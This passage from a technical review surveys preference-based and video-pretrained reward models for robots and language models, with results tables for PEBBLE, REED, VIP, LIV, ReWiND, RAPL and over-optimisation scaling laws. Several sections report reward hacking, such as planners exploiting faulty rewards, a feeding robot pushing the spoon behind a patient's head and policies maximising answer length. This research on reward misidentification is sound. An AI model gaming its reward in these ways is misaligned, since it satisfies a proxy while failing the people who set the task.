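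The next table compares the methods on the same tasks with a perfect scripted teacher. A score of 1 means that the policy earned as much true reward as one trained on the true reward directly, averaged over the course of training:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | REED, contrastive | REED, distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Two-legged walking | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
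| Four-legged walking | 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Four-legged walking | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah running | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Cheetah running | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Pressing a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.49 | collapsed |
| Pressing a button | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.65 | collapsed |
| Sweeping an object | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.21 | collapsed |
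| Sweeping an object | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.47 | collapsed |

Each score averages ten runs, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, so small differences mean little. REED's advantage was largest at 50 labels in two-legged walking and running, but in four-legged walking it was larger at 500. SURF helped in nearly every task at the low label counts but did much worse than PEBBLE in running with 500 labels.

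The distillation version collapsed on the robot-arm tasks because successive observations look almost the same. The network can then reach a nearly perfect match by giving every state the same features. The contrastive loss penalises this, since identical features can't distinguish the correct next state from other states.

### How large REED's saving is

Metcalf and colleagues report that REED needs only a tenth as many labels as PEBBLE, but their fuller results suggest a smaller reduction on two of the three walking and running tasks. In two-legged walking, PEBBLE scored 0.59 with 250 labels and 0.74 with 500, so REED's 0.62 to 0.66 with 50 labels corresponds to about 300 to 370 PEBBLE labels, a six- to sevenfold reduction. In running, REED's 0.70 corresponds to about 200 PEBBLE labels, a fourfold reduction. With 50 labels, REED beat PEBBLE's 500-label score only on the four-legged robot,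 and only in its distillation version. The abstract gives REED 83% of the true-reward performance on that task with 50 labels, but the main table gives 65% and lists 83% for a competing method, Meta-Reward-Net.

REED also changes the design of the reward network, which could explain some of the gain. Metcalf and colleagues tested PEBBLE with the new network but without the prediction loss, and concluded that the design made no meaningful difference. This holds for two-legged walking, where the new network alone scored 0.68 with 500 labels, slightly below the original's 0.74. But on two robot arm tasks with 2,500 labels, it scored higher than both PEBBLE and contrastive REED, reaching 0.58 on pressing a button and 0.33 on sweeping. The prediction loss therefore seems to have lowered performance on those tasks.

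A second control replaced the prediction task with matching altered copies of the same camera image, much as CURL does. In two-legged walking from images, the scores were:

| Reward model | 50 labels | 250 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| PEBBLE with matching of altered copies | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| PEBBLE with contrastive REED | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Matching copies had no effect at 50 labels, while predicting the next state helped at every label count. Both objectives were self-supervised and trained on the policy's experience, so this comparison gives better evidence that learning how the environment changes is useful than most of the cloning studies do.

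The four methods reduce the need for human labels in different ways, so a developer could combine some of them. PEBBLE improves the clips that people see, SURF adds pairs that people never see, and Bayesian REX and REED improve the features. REED already includes PEBBLE's exploration stage, and Metcalf and colleagues suggest adding SURF's pseudo-labels too.

### Teachers that make mistakes

A scripted teacher that never errs makes every label worth more than a person's would be. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark of simulated teachers with human-like flaws. Most of them are variations on one formula:

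$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,(r_t^A-r_t^B)\Big)$$

H is the length of the clip. The perfect teacher has an infinite β and a γ of 1. The noisy teacher has a β of 1, so it often errs when two clips are close in quality. The short-sighted teacher has a γ of 0.9, so a reward ten steps before the end of a clip counts 35% as much as one at the end. A fourth teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, a fifth skips pairs in which both clips are poor, and a sixth labels near-ties as equal.

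Both PEBBLE and the 2017 method did fairly well when the labels were correct but often did poorly when some were wrong. Letting the teacher skip pairs or declare ties helped on the four-legged robot, where it sometimes worked better than requiring a correct choice every time.

Metcalf and colleagues tested REED on these teachers as well. With 500 labels, the scores were:

| Teacher | PEBBLE, two legs | REED, two legs | PEBBLE, four legs | REED, four legs |
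|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 1.10 |
| Short-sighted | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Noisy on close pairs | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

The REED columns show the contrastive version. Metcalf and colleagues write that its benefits are especially pronounced when labels are wrong. When the perfect teacher was replaced by one that was wrong 10% of the time, its lead grew slightly on the two-legged task, from 0.16 to 0.20, but shrank on the four-legged task, from 0.54 to 0.16.

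An error rate of 10% may also be optimistic. A teacher that errs at random on one label in ten would give the same answer twice 82% of the time, while Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulated rater of text would do so about 62% of the time. People may be more consistent when judging whether a robot has fallen over, but their mistakes are less random, so collecting more labels may not correct them.

### What people's labels were worth

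Christiano and colleagues compared human labels with scripted ones. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient. On most Atari games, 5,500 human labels gave results similar to or slightly worse than the same number of scripted labels, and often comparable to 3,300 scripted labels. In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, and one of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the robot tasks.

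Human labels sometimes produced better policies than the true reward did. In the racing game Enduro, a policy exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns points. The contractors who provided the labels rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the policy trained on their labels outperformed the one trained on the true score. On a four-legged robot called Ant, human labels led to better performance than scripted ones because the instructions told people to prefer clips where the robot stood upright.

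PEBBLE's experiments with human feedback are encouraging but informal. The researchers taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 labels, while Christiano and colleagues had used 900. They also used 200 labels to teach a two-legged robot to walk on both legs. A policy trained on the benchmark's own reward had earned top scores by walking on one leg. The researchers gave the labels themselves and judged the results from videos, so the comparison between 50 and 900 labels isn't a reliable measure of how many fewer labels PEBBLE needs.

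The published label savings for SURF and REED come only from experiments with simulated teachers. Brown and colleagues played several games themselves, some deliberately badly, but only to check whether the finished reward ranked those games correctly. These savings may disappear with real people, as *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* found for the savings from active queries. A similar test for pretrained features would compare REED with PEBBLE at several label counts, using the same human raters for both.

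## Robot reward models pretrained on video

In simulation, a scripted teacher has access to the true reward, but a robot in a real kitchen has only camera images. Videos of people doing housework can replace some of the missing reward labels. When someone puts a cup on a shelf, later frames usually show the task closer to completion, so frame order is a weak label for progress, much as votes on a forum answer are a weak label for quality.

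### Distance to a goal image

Suppose the developer has a photo of the cup on the shelf. An encoder can turn this photo and the current camera image into feature vectors, and the robot can get a reward whenever a movement brings the vectors closer. This works only if the distance between the vectors reflects how much of the task remains, which most encoders' training doesn't ensure.

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *VIP*, trained an encoder for this purpose. VIP (Value-Implicit Pre-training) uses the same human video as R3M but ignores the written descriptions. It treats the last frame g of every clip as that clip's goal. With d(o, g) as the distance between the features of a frame o and those of the goal, the loss is:

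$$L=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[d(o_1,g)\big]+\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,1+\gamma d(o_{t+1},g)-d(o_t,g)}\big]$$

The first term pulls the opening frame towards the goal. The second grows when the next frame is no closer to the goal. Ideally, each frame's distance to the goal is 1 plus γ times the next frame's distance, where γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.98, the last four frames of a clip are at distances 2.94, 1.98, 1 and 0, so the distance is roughly the number of steps remaining. The loss doesn't involve actions, so the encoder can learn from video of people.

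The reward for a step is the reduction in distance:

$$r_t=d(o_t,g)-d(o_{t+1},g)$$

A made-up attempt at shelving the cup might go as follows:

| Moment | Distance to goal image | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Arm at rest | 10.0 | |
| Gripper reaches the cup | 8.5 | +1.5 |
| Cup in the air | 6.0 | +2.5 |
| Arm pauses | 6.0 | 0 |
| Cup sinks back towards the counter | 7.0 | −1.0 |
| Cup above the shelf | 3.0 | +4.0 |
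| Cup on the shelf | 0.5 | +2.5 |

As with the Playhouse reward, the steps add up to the total change, which is 9.5 here. The only human input for the task is the goal photo.

Ma and colleagues tested VIP's reward on 12 simulated kitchen tasks, each from three camera angles. A planner tried sequences of movements in the simulator and kept those with the highest reward. It solved about 30% of the tasks with VIP, and 44% when it could try more sequences. With R3M's features or those of an ordinary image classifier, trying more sequences often made the results worse, because a planner that searches more finds more ways to exploit a faulty reward. VIP and R3M were about equally good for behavioural cloning, with average success rates of 53.6% and 55.9%, so features that help a policy choose actions don't necessarily give a usable reward.

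The real-robot experiment separates the two uses. Using 20 to 30 recordings per task, the team compared plain cloning with a version in which steps with a higher reward count more. The table shows success rates over ten trials:

| Task | VIP, plain | VIP, weighted by reward | R3M, plain | R3M, weighted by reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a drawer | 50 | 100 | 10 | 80 |
| Pushing a bottle | 50 | 90 | 50 | 70 |
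| Putting a toy melon on a plate | 10 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Folding a towel | 20 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

The two VIP columns use the same encoder and recordings, so the difference comes from the reward. Ten trials per task is a small sample, but the gain is large and appears on every task.

VIP requires a goal that can be shown in one still image, so it can't take instructions about how to reach that goal. Its distance is also symmetric, which implies that putting spilled milk back in a glass is as easy as spilling it.

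### Goals in words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *LIV*, let the developer describe the goal in a sentence. LIV (Language-Image Value learning) adds an InfoNCE term to the VIP loss, which matches the last frame g of each video with the video's description l:

$$L_{\text{LIV}}=L_{\text{VIP}}-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{\cos(g,l)}}{\text{mean}_{g'}\,e^{\cos(g',l)}}\right]$$

Here g′ ranges over the last frames in the batch, and the cosine compares feature vectors. After training, the vector for "apple in black pot" should lie close to images of an apple in a black pot, so it can replace the goal image in the reward. (LIV's version of the VIP loss has the signs given above. The 2022 paper prints the two distances in the exponent with their signs reversed, which doesn't follow from its own derivation.)

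LIV started from CLIP's weights and trained on 90,000 clips of people working in kitchens. People had described the clips, but not to train robots.

The sentence reward worked poorly in a new setting until the team fine-tuned it on data from that setting. The table shows how often a planner succeeded with each reward. LOREL is an earlier reward model trained to classify whether the change between two images completes an instruction.

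| Reward model | Simulated kitchen, success % | Simulated tabletop, success % |
|---|---|---|
| LIV, pretrained only | 1.3 | 29.7 |
| LIV, fine-tuned | 20.0 | 55.2 |
| LOREL, trained from scratch | 9.6 | 47.9 |
| LOREL, starting from R3M | 16.8 | 47.5 |

Fine-tuning used 250 demonstrations in the kitchen and 50,000 episodes of random movement on the tabletop, where the simulator supplied the descriptions. With that data, fine-tuned LIV beat a reward model trained from scratch by 7 to 10 points. Some of this gap may come from the difference in training objectives, since starting from a pretrained model helped LOREL only in the kitchen.

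### When later isn't better

Time order is usually a good guide to progress over a successful video as a whole, but it can be wrong at individual moments. Suppose a person takes ten seconds to shelve a cup and stands still from the fourth second to the seventh. If each frame's label is the fraction of the video that has passed, the labels rise from 0.4 to 0.7 while nothing changes. A network that scores one image at a time must give these identical frames the same score, and the score that minimizes squared error is their average label, 0.55. If the network instead receives the whole sequence, it can fit the labels exactly by counting frames, without learning what progress on the task looks like.

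Retries cause a worse error. If the person drops the cup halfway through and picks it up again, the frame with the cup on the floor gets a higher label than the earlier frame with the cup in hand. In a failed attempt, the last frame gets the highest label even though the cup never reached the shelf. Failed attempts affect VIP less, because it learns only how to get from one frame to another, and the developer chooses the goal. But a detour in the video still makes the goal seem further away than it is.

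A rising distance to the goal sometimes reflects a real detour. In one video of a robot putting a hat on a bottle, LIV's distance rose when the robot lifted the hat needlessly high. However, in the team's own robot recordings, most of which were successful demonstrations, the distance rose in 24% of the steps for VIP, 32% for R3M and 44% for CLIP. Some of these rises may also reflect detours, but each one would penalise the robot for copying the demonstration.

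A model trained to predict the time order of frames can also do so without using the instruction, by measuring how much the scene has changed, because frames further apart in time tend to look more different. Ma and colleagues found this in R3M's language score. In the simulated kitchen, a planner using that score succeeded 8.8% of the time with the correct instruction and 12.1% with a random one. With fine-tuned LIV, the success rate fell from 20.0% with the correct instruction to zero with a random one, as it should if the reward depends on the instruction.

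### Making failures by rewinding

A reward model trained only on successful videos has never seen an attempt go wrong, and people rarely want to record failures on purpose. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, create them from successful recordings. Their reward model R receives the frames so far and an instruction z, and predicts progress from 0 to 1:

$$L=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(R(o_{1:t},z)-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(o'_{1:t},z)^2+L_{\text{rewind}}$$

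T is the length of the video. The second term uses a video o′ of another task, so progress should be zero throughout. The third uses a video that is cut at a random point and then played partly backwards from there. Suppose a ten-frame video shows a robot grasping a cup at frame 6. Cutting the video there and rewinding three frames gives the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, 3, which looks as if the robot let go of the cup and backed away. The progress labels rise to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3.

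The team marked the position of only the first frame to prevent the model from counting frames. The image and sentence encoders stayed frozen, and a small transformer on top learned to predict progress. The training data were five demonstrations of each of 20 tasks in the target environment, plus about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot data.

The team then tested the model on 17 unseen tasks from Meta-World, a simulated tabletop benchmark. The first column of scores below measures how consistently the reward increased over time in successful videos. The second measures how well the reward ranked a policy's failed, nearly successful and successful attempts. Both are rank correlations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

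| Reward model | Time order in successes | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Without rewound videos | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Without the public robot data | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Without demonstrations from the target environment | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| With every frame's position marked | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Video-Language Critic | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Gemini, prompted with shuffled frames | 0.57 | 0.32 |
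| LIV, fine-tuned | 0.55 | 0.47 |

The Video-Language Critic learns to score later frames of a video higher. Its scores followed time order fairly well in successful videos, but it tended to rank failures above successes. Marking every frame's position had a similar but milder effect, improving agreement with time order while making the ranking of successes against failures worse. Agreement with time order on demonstrations is therefore a poor test of a reward model, because most attempts during reinforcement learning fail.

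The row without target demonstrations shows that hundreds of thousands of recordings from other robots were not enough to train a reward model that works in a new scene. ReWiND also needed 100 demonstrations from that scene, none of which showed the test tasks.

Policies trained with ReWiND reached a 79% success rate on eight unseen simulated tasks, about twice the rate with the Video-Language Critic. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice with ReWiND raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%, while practice with the Video-Language Critic raised it from 8% to 10%. The robot already had demonstrations for two of the five tasks.

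A person watched the real robot during practice, reset the scene and signalled each success, which earned the policy a bonus. The method therefore avoids the need for new demonstrations, but a person must still judge every attempt. In simulation, training with the success signal alone left the policy's success rate near zero, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the progress reward. The progress reward didn't help policies that started out confidently performing the wrong task.

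Rewinding a demonstration produces only failures that look like a success in reverse. A robot that knocks a cup over or puts it on the wrong shelf produces frames that no rewound demonstration contains. Zhang and colleagues also found that the reward tracked progress poorly in a successful demonstration of two arms scrubbing a plate, probably because the public data included no two-armed robots and the camera's view was partly blocked.

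### General reward models in 2026

Developers have since fine-tuned much larger vision-language models to judge robot videos. *RoboReward* (2026) introduced a training set, two reward models with four and eight billion parameters, and a benchmark of real-robot attempts with human-verified labels. The larger model was the most accurate overall of 22 models, some of which were much bigger general-purpose systems. More accurate reward models also produced better policies, both in simulation and on real robots. This is encouraging because accuracy and policy quality diverged for POLAR. But the leading general-purpose models were still much less accurate on some robots and scenes than on others, and even small reward errors could affect the policy.

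*Robometer* (2026) scales up reward models with comparisons between trajectories. Comparing a failed attempt with a successful one avoids having to decide how much progress each frame of the failure represents. *Large Reward Models* (2026) uses vision-language models to generate rewards while the robot practises.

### Asking people what is alike

People care about how a robot does a task as well as how much progress it makes. A robot that squeezes a bag of crisps in the middle gets it off the table as quickly as one that holds it by the edge. Labels based on time order are the same for both, so the developer has to ask a person which grip is better.

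Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, ask about similarity before asking about preferences. A person sees three movements of a robot arm carrying a mug and picks the two that are most alike. For the chosen pair P₁ and P₂ and the odd one out N, the loss is:

$$L=\max\big(d(P_1,P_2)-d(P_1,N)+\alpha,\;0\big)+\max\big(d(P_2,P_1)-d(P_2,N)+\alpha,\;0\big)$$

The loss is zero once the odd one out is further from each of the other two than they are from each other by at least the margin α. This is a contrastive objective in which a person, rather than a rule such as cropping the same image twice, chooses the matching pair. Two movements that stay low over the table and far from the laptop should get similar features, even if their paths look different. The developer then freezes the features and fits a reward head for each user with the Bradley–Terry loss. SIRL takes the positions of the robot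 and the objects as input, so it hasn't been shown to work from video.

In simulation, the team compared SIRL with features learned from the same number of ordinary preference questions. With 1,000 questions, rewards built on SIRL's features predicted new preferences more accurately in both test environments. With 100 questions, SIRL's features were no better than random features for the robot arm. Random features often beat those learned from preferences, probably because the preference-trained features had picked up accidental patterns in their training data.

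Ten people then answered 100 similarity questions each, followed by 100 preference questions. Features learned from their pooled similarity answers gave better rewards than random features, even for a person whose similarity answers the team had left out. The improvement was much smaller than in simulation, and the study did not compare these features with ones learned from preferences. Asking a thousand similarity questions is reasonable if many users or tasks share the features, but a developer who needs only one reward might do better to make them all preference questions.

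### Matching behaviour to preferred videos

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, apply a related idea to video in a method called RAPL (Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning). A person ranks three videos, and the best one, i, becomes the reference. The encoder then learns to place the second-best, j, closer to it than the worst, k:

$$P=\sigma\big(d(i,k)-d(i,j)\big)$$

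If the distances are 1.0 and 2.5, the model gives the person's ranking a probability of 0.82. POLAR's fine-tuning on ranked answers has the same structure.

The distance between two videos comes from optimal transport, which pairs up their frames so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Two videos of the same behaviour can then match even if one is slower. There is no reward head. During reinforcement learning, the method pairs the robot's frames with those of a preferred video o⁺, and each frame's reward is minus its mismatch:

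$$r(o_t)=-\sum_{t'}\mu_{t,t'}\,c\big(\phi(o_t),\phi(o^+_{t'})\big)$$

The weight μ records how strongly two frames are paired, and c is the mismatch between their features φ.

One simulated task was to push an object to a target without entering a forbidden zone. A progress-based reward, built from 500 demonstrations, gave high scores to videos of pushes that crossed the zone. RAPL, trained on 150 rankings by a simulated person, gave those videos low scores.

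The main comparison used a simulated robot arm that had to push two objects together instead of one at a time. With 150 rankings, RAPL's policy succeeded about 70% of the time, close to a policy trained on the true reward. A policy trained on a reward learned directly from the same 150 rankings succeeded about 10% of the time at most. Direct learning improved with 300 rankings, but RAPL with 150 still did 75% better. RAPL's success rate was about 58% with 50 rankings and 45% with 25.

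Both methods started from the same pretrained image encoder and adjusted only its last layer, so these results don't measure a saving from pretraining. RAPL also had ten expert demonstrations to match against, which the direct method didn't use. Demonstrations alone weren't enough, since matching the same videos using features from R3M or several other encoders succeeded at most about 10% of the time.

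Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, repeated the comparison with human rankings and a real robot. They first cloned a policy from 100 demonstrations of each task. A person then ranked videos of its attempts, preferring, for instance, that the robot pick up a cup by the handle. RAPL learned from 20 of these rankings and produced 200 more by itself, which the team used to fine-tune the policy. The table shows how often the person approved of the resulting behaviour, over 15 trials:

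| Source of the rankings for fine-tuning | Human rankings | Cup, % | Fork, % | Crisps, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the cloned policy) | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| RAPL | 20 | 80 | 50 | 70 |
| Reward learned directly | 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Reward learned directly | 60 | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| The person | 100 | 70 | 70 | 60 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that RAPL needs a fifth as many human rankings as the direct method. On average over the three tasks, RAPL with 20 rankings matched the direct method with 100, although it did worse on the fork task. It also beat the direct method with 60 rankings on every task, but two of those gaps were only ten points, or one or two trials out of 15. Collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day, so at that rate, using 20 rankings instead of 100 would cut the work from half a day to about a tenth of a day.

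## What pretraining puts into the reward besides human judgement

Tian and colleagues used 20 human rankings to change how a robot picks up a cup. Twenty rankings can determine only a small part of a reward, so most of the rest comes from the pretrained network, including rewards for things that nobody meant to reward.

### Two features that always agree

Suppose people compare clips of a robot shelving a cup. In every labelled pair, the better clip ends with the cup on the shelf and the arm raised, and the worse clip ends with neither. The labels fit a reward for shelving the cup and a reward for raising the arm equally well, so the reward is underdetermined.

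The encoder has one feature for each. If its pretraining videos were mostly of moving arms, raising the arm might change the arm feature by 2, while shelving the cup changes the cup feature by only 0.5. The developer fits a linear head to 71 such pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss plus half the squared length of the weights. Every pair pushes the weights in the same direction, and the best weights are almost exactly 0.5 for the cup and 2 for the arm. Shelving the cup therefore adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the score, and raising the arm adds 2 × 2 = 4. An encoder pretrained on photos of crockery might have the feature sizes the other way round:

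| Encoder | Score for cup on shelf, arm lowered | Score for empty gripper, arm raised |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on moving arms | 0.25 | 4.00 |
| Pretrained on crockery | 4.00 | 0.25 |

Both heads rank all 71 pairs correctly, giving each correct ranking a probability of 0.99. But a policy trained on the first reward would learn to wave an empty gripper. More pairs of the same kind wouldn't help, but six pairs comparing a shelved cup and a lowered arm with an empty raised gripper would be enough to reverse the ranking.

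In language models too, the pretraining run affects which answers a reward model prefers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained Google's T5 model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned five reward models from each copy on the same human preferences. At the largest size, the 25 reward models for summaries were almost equally accurate, with a mean of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Models from the same run also tended to overrate the same answers, so checking one against another can miss these errors. Anthropic's split-data check on its assistant had this weakness.

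### High accuracy and poor policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed how badly an accurate reward model can fail in simulated control. Their reward networks were small and started from random weights, with a list of measurements such as joint angles as input. A scripted teacher labelled 52,326 pairs for each task:

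| Task | Reward model's test accuracy, % | Policy success with learned reward, % | Policy success with true reward, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding a person | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

The learned feeding reward gave 277 points to the policy trained on it and only 124 to the far better policy trained on the true reward, which shows that the reinforcement learning had worked but the reward was wrong. In most of the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to favour a smaller signed distance between the two. That distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, and the policy moved the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, the arm learned to spin because high speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data.

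More labels raised success on feeding from 6% with 780 pairs to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with the full set. Success on the other two tasks never got above 10%. On a running task, the reward learned from the larger sets roughly agreed with the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the inputs.

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions:

- Irrelevant inputs made the reaching policy worse almost in proportion to their number. Removing them didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was one that the true reward does depend on.
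- A noisy teacher, who mislabelled only about 3% of pairs, left test accuracy high but made the policies much worse. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%.
- Hiding the food from the reward model cut feeding success from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.
- A larger reward network was closer to the true reward on the training recordings but further from it on the behaviour that the policy ended up with.

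A pretrained encoder supplies the inputs to a reward head, so the first and third results probably apply to the reward head too. The encoder will usually have many features irrelevant to the task, and it may lack one that matters. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the resulting kind of error reward confusion and compares it to the game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right and an agent can learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

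### Values from the base model

Reward models also inherit preferences about values from the language models they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used word lists that psychologists had compiled for agency (freedom, success, ability) and communion (love, family, friendship), and repeated the test with 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing.

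Across ten leading open reward models, those built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Google's Gemma did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The order reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect values rather than a bias toward certain words. On average, five of the ten highest-scoring words for Gemma-based models were about communion and none were about agency. For Llama-based models, 3.7 were about communion and 2.3 about agency. One developer had trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data. The Gemma version's top answers were variants of "Love", and the Llama version's were variants of "Freedom".

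To find where this came from, Christian and colleagues compared the base models' own probabilities for each word. For POLAR, the log ratio of two policies' probabilities served as a reward, and the same idea works here, except that words neither model would ever say can have enormous ratios. They therefore weighted the ratio by the average probability:

$$\text{score}=\tfrac12(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

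If Gemma gives a word a probability p of 0.1 and Llama a probability q of 0.6, the score is 0.63. A junk word with probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶ has a much larger log ratio, but a score of only 0.000007. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

The team then trained its own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then persisted. About 100,000 preference pairs largely removed it. A reward model built on Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and 106,000 pairs didn't close its gap with either. Both figures are about 200 times the 500 or so labels at which pretraining looks most useful.

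A second developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparison pairs. They were trained with an extra loss that preserves the network's ability to write text. Askell and colleagues found a similar loss essential for preference model pretraining, so the loss that protects useful features may also protect the base model's values, though nobody has tested this directly.

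The study shows that reward models differ, but not which of them is further from what people want. Reward models also don't usually score one-word answers, although earlier work found similar patterns in slightly longer answers.

### Over-optimisation

A policy trained hard against a reward model will find its errors. Over-optimisation is the point at which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the policy's output falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stand in for people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, smaller "proxy" reward models trained on those labels, and the team tracked the gold score as policies optimised against the proxies. Two formulas fitted the results:

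$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here R is the gain in gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. For best-of-N sampling, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain is 0.90 at N = 10, peaks at 1.25 near N = 1,400 and falls to 1.16 at N = 60,000.

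Larger reward models and more labels both gave better gold scores. But below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, even though all started from pretrained GPT-3 networks. Evidently, a few hundred labels weren't enough even with pretraining of that generation. A penalty for moving away from the initial policy had only the same effect as stopping training early, and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from that policy.

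Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the number of labels limits the gain. If K is the divergence the developer allows and M the number of comparisons, the gain Δ satisfies:

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

In this formula, σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the fraction of all answers that suit a given prompt. If p is 1%, going from 1,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the limit from 2.5σ to 3.9σ. K should grow with the logarithm of M, so a developer with few labels should stop optimising sooner.

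In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain closely followed the square root of log M, even when noise had flipped a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. But the theory assumes that a comparison carries no information about answers nobody compared, whereas pretraining is meant to carry information over to new answers. All the proxies were also Qwen3 networks. Developers therefore can't use the bound to predict how much a better starting network would raise the limit.

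### Do pretrained reward models hold up better?

The most direct evidence comes from GRAM-R². Wang and colleagues trained policies against several reward models and scored the policies with a separate reward model, trained on data similar to the test prompts. With the other reward models, this separate score began to fall early in training while the reward kept rising. With GRAM-R², the separate score rose throughout. They credit both the self-training on unlabelled pairs and the written reasons, so the result can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

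*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* reports results that support the same conclusion. Reinforcement learning against the larger POLAR model raised Llama-3.1-8B's Arena Hard score from 42.3 to 62.0, while four of the five other reward models, including WorldPM, lowered it to between 37 and 40. All five of those models raised the AlpacaEval score, which suggests that the policies had learned something that AlpacaEval's judge rewards and Arena Hard's doesn't. However, POLAR also had a reference answer for every prompt, which alone could make it harder to exploit.

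Although WorldPM-72B was trained on millions of votes, a policy trained against it in the *Echo-N1* experiments still pushed its answers to the maximum length. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that top-scoring reward models often failed to improve a policy when they started from a different network than the policy did. Among reward models that shared the policy's starting point, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to similarly good policies. So the pretraining a reward model shares with its policy can matter more than its benchmark score. No published comparison yet varies only the pretraining and plots over-optimisation for several numbers of preference labels.

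### Better features

Richer pretraining can also remove shortcuts. In the itch-scratching task, more labels, a larger network, perfect labels and the removal of irrelevant inputs all failed. Success rose sharply only when Tien and colleagues added by hand an input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched correctly. The network already had all the measurements needed to work this out but hadn't learned to combine them. Pretraining on video could plausibly supply such a feature. In language, the next-token loss countered the shallow features that Askell and colleagues saw when they pretrained on preferences alone, and WorldPM relied less on style as it grew. Li and colleagues' two caption-trained heads show that a benchmark may not reveal which features a reward relies on.

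### Labels aimed at the ambiguity

The six extra pairs in the cup example worked because they separated the two features. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, found that pretrained networks are good at choosing such examples. Suppose a classifier has seen only red squares and blue circles. The label of a blue square would show whether the user meant colour or shape, and a network with separate features for the two will be uncertain about it. Labelling the examples a network was least certain about reduced the number of labels needed by up to a factor of five for pretrained networks, but networks without pretraining gained nothing or got worse. These were classification tasks, and nobody has shown the same reduction for a reward that a policy then optimises.

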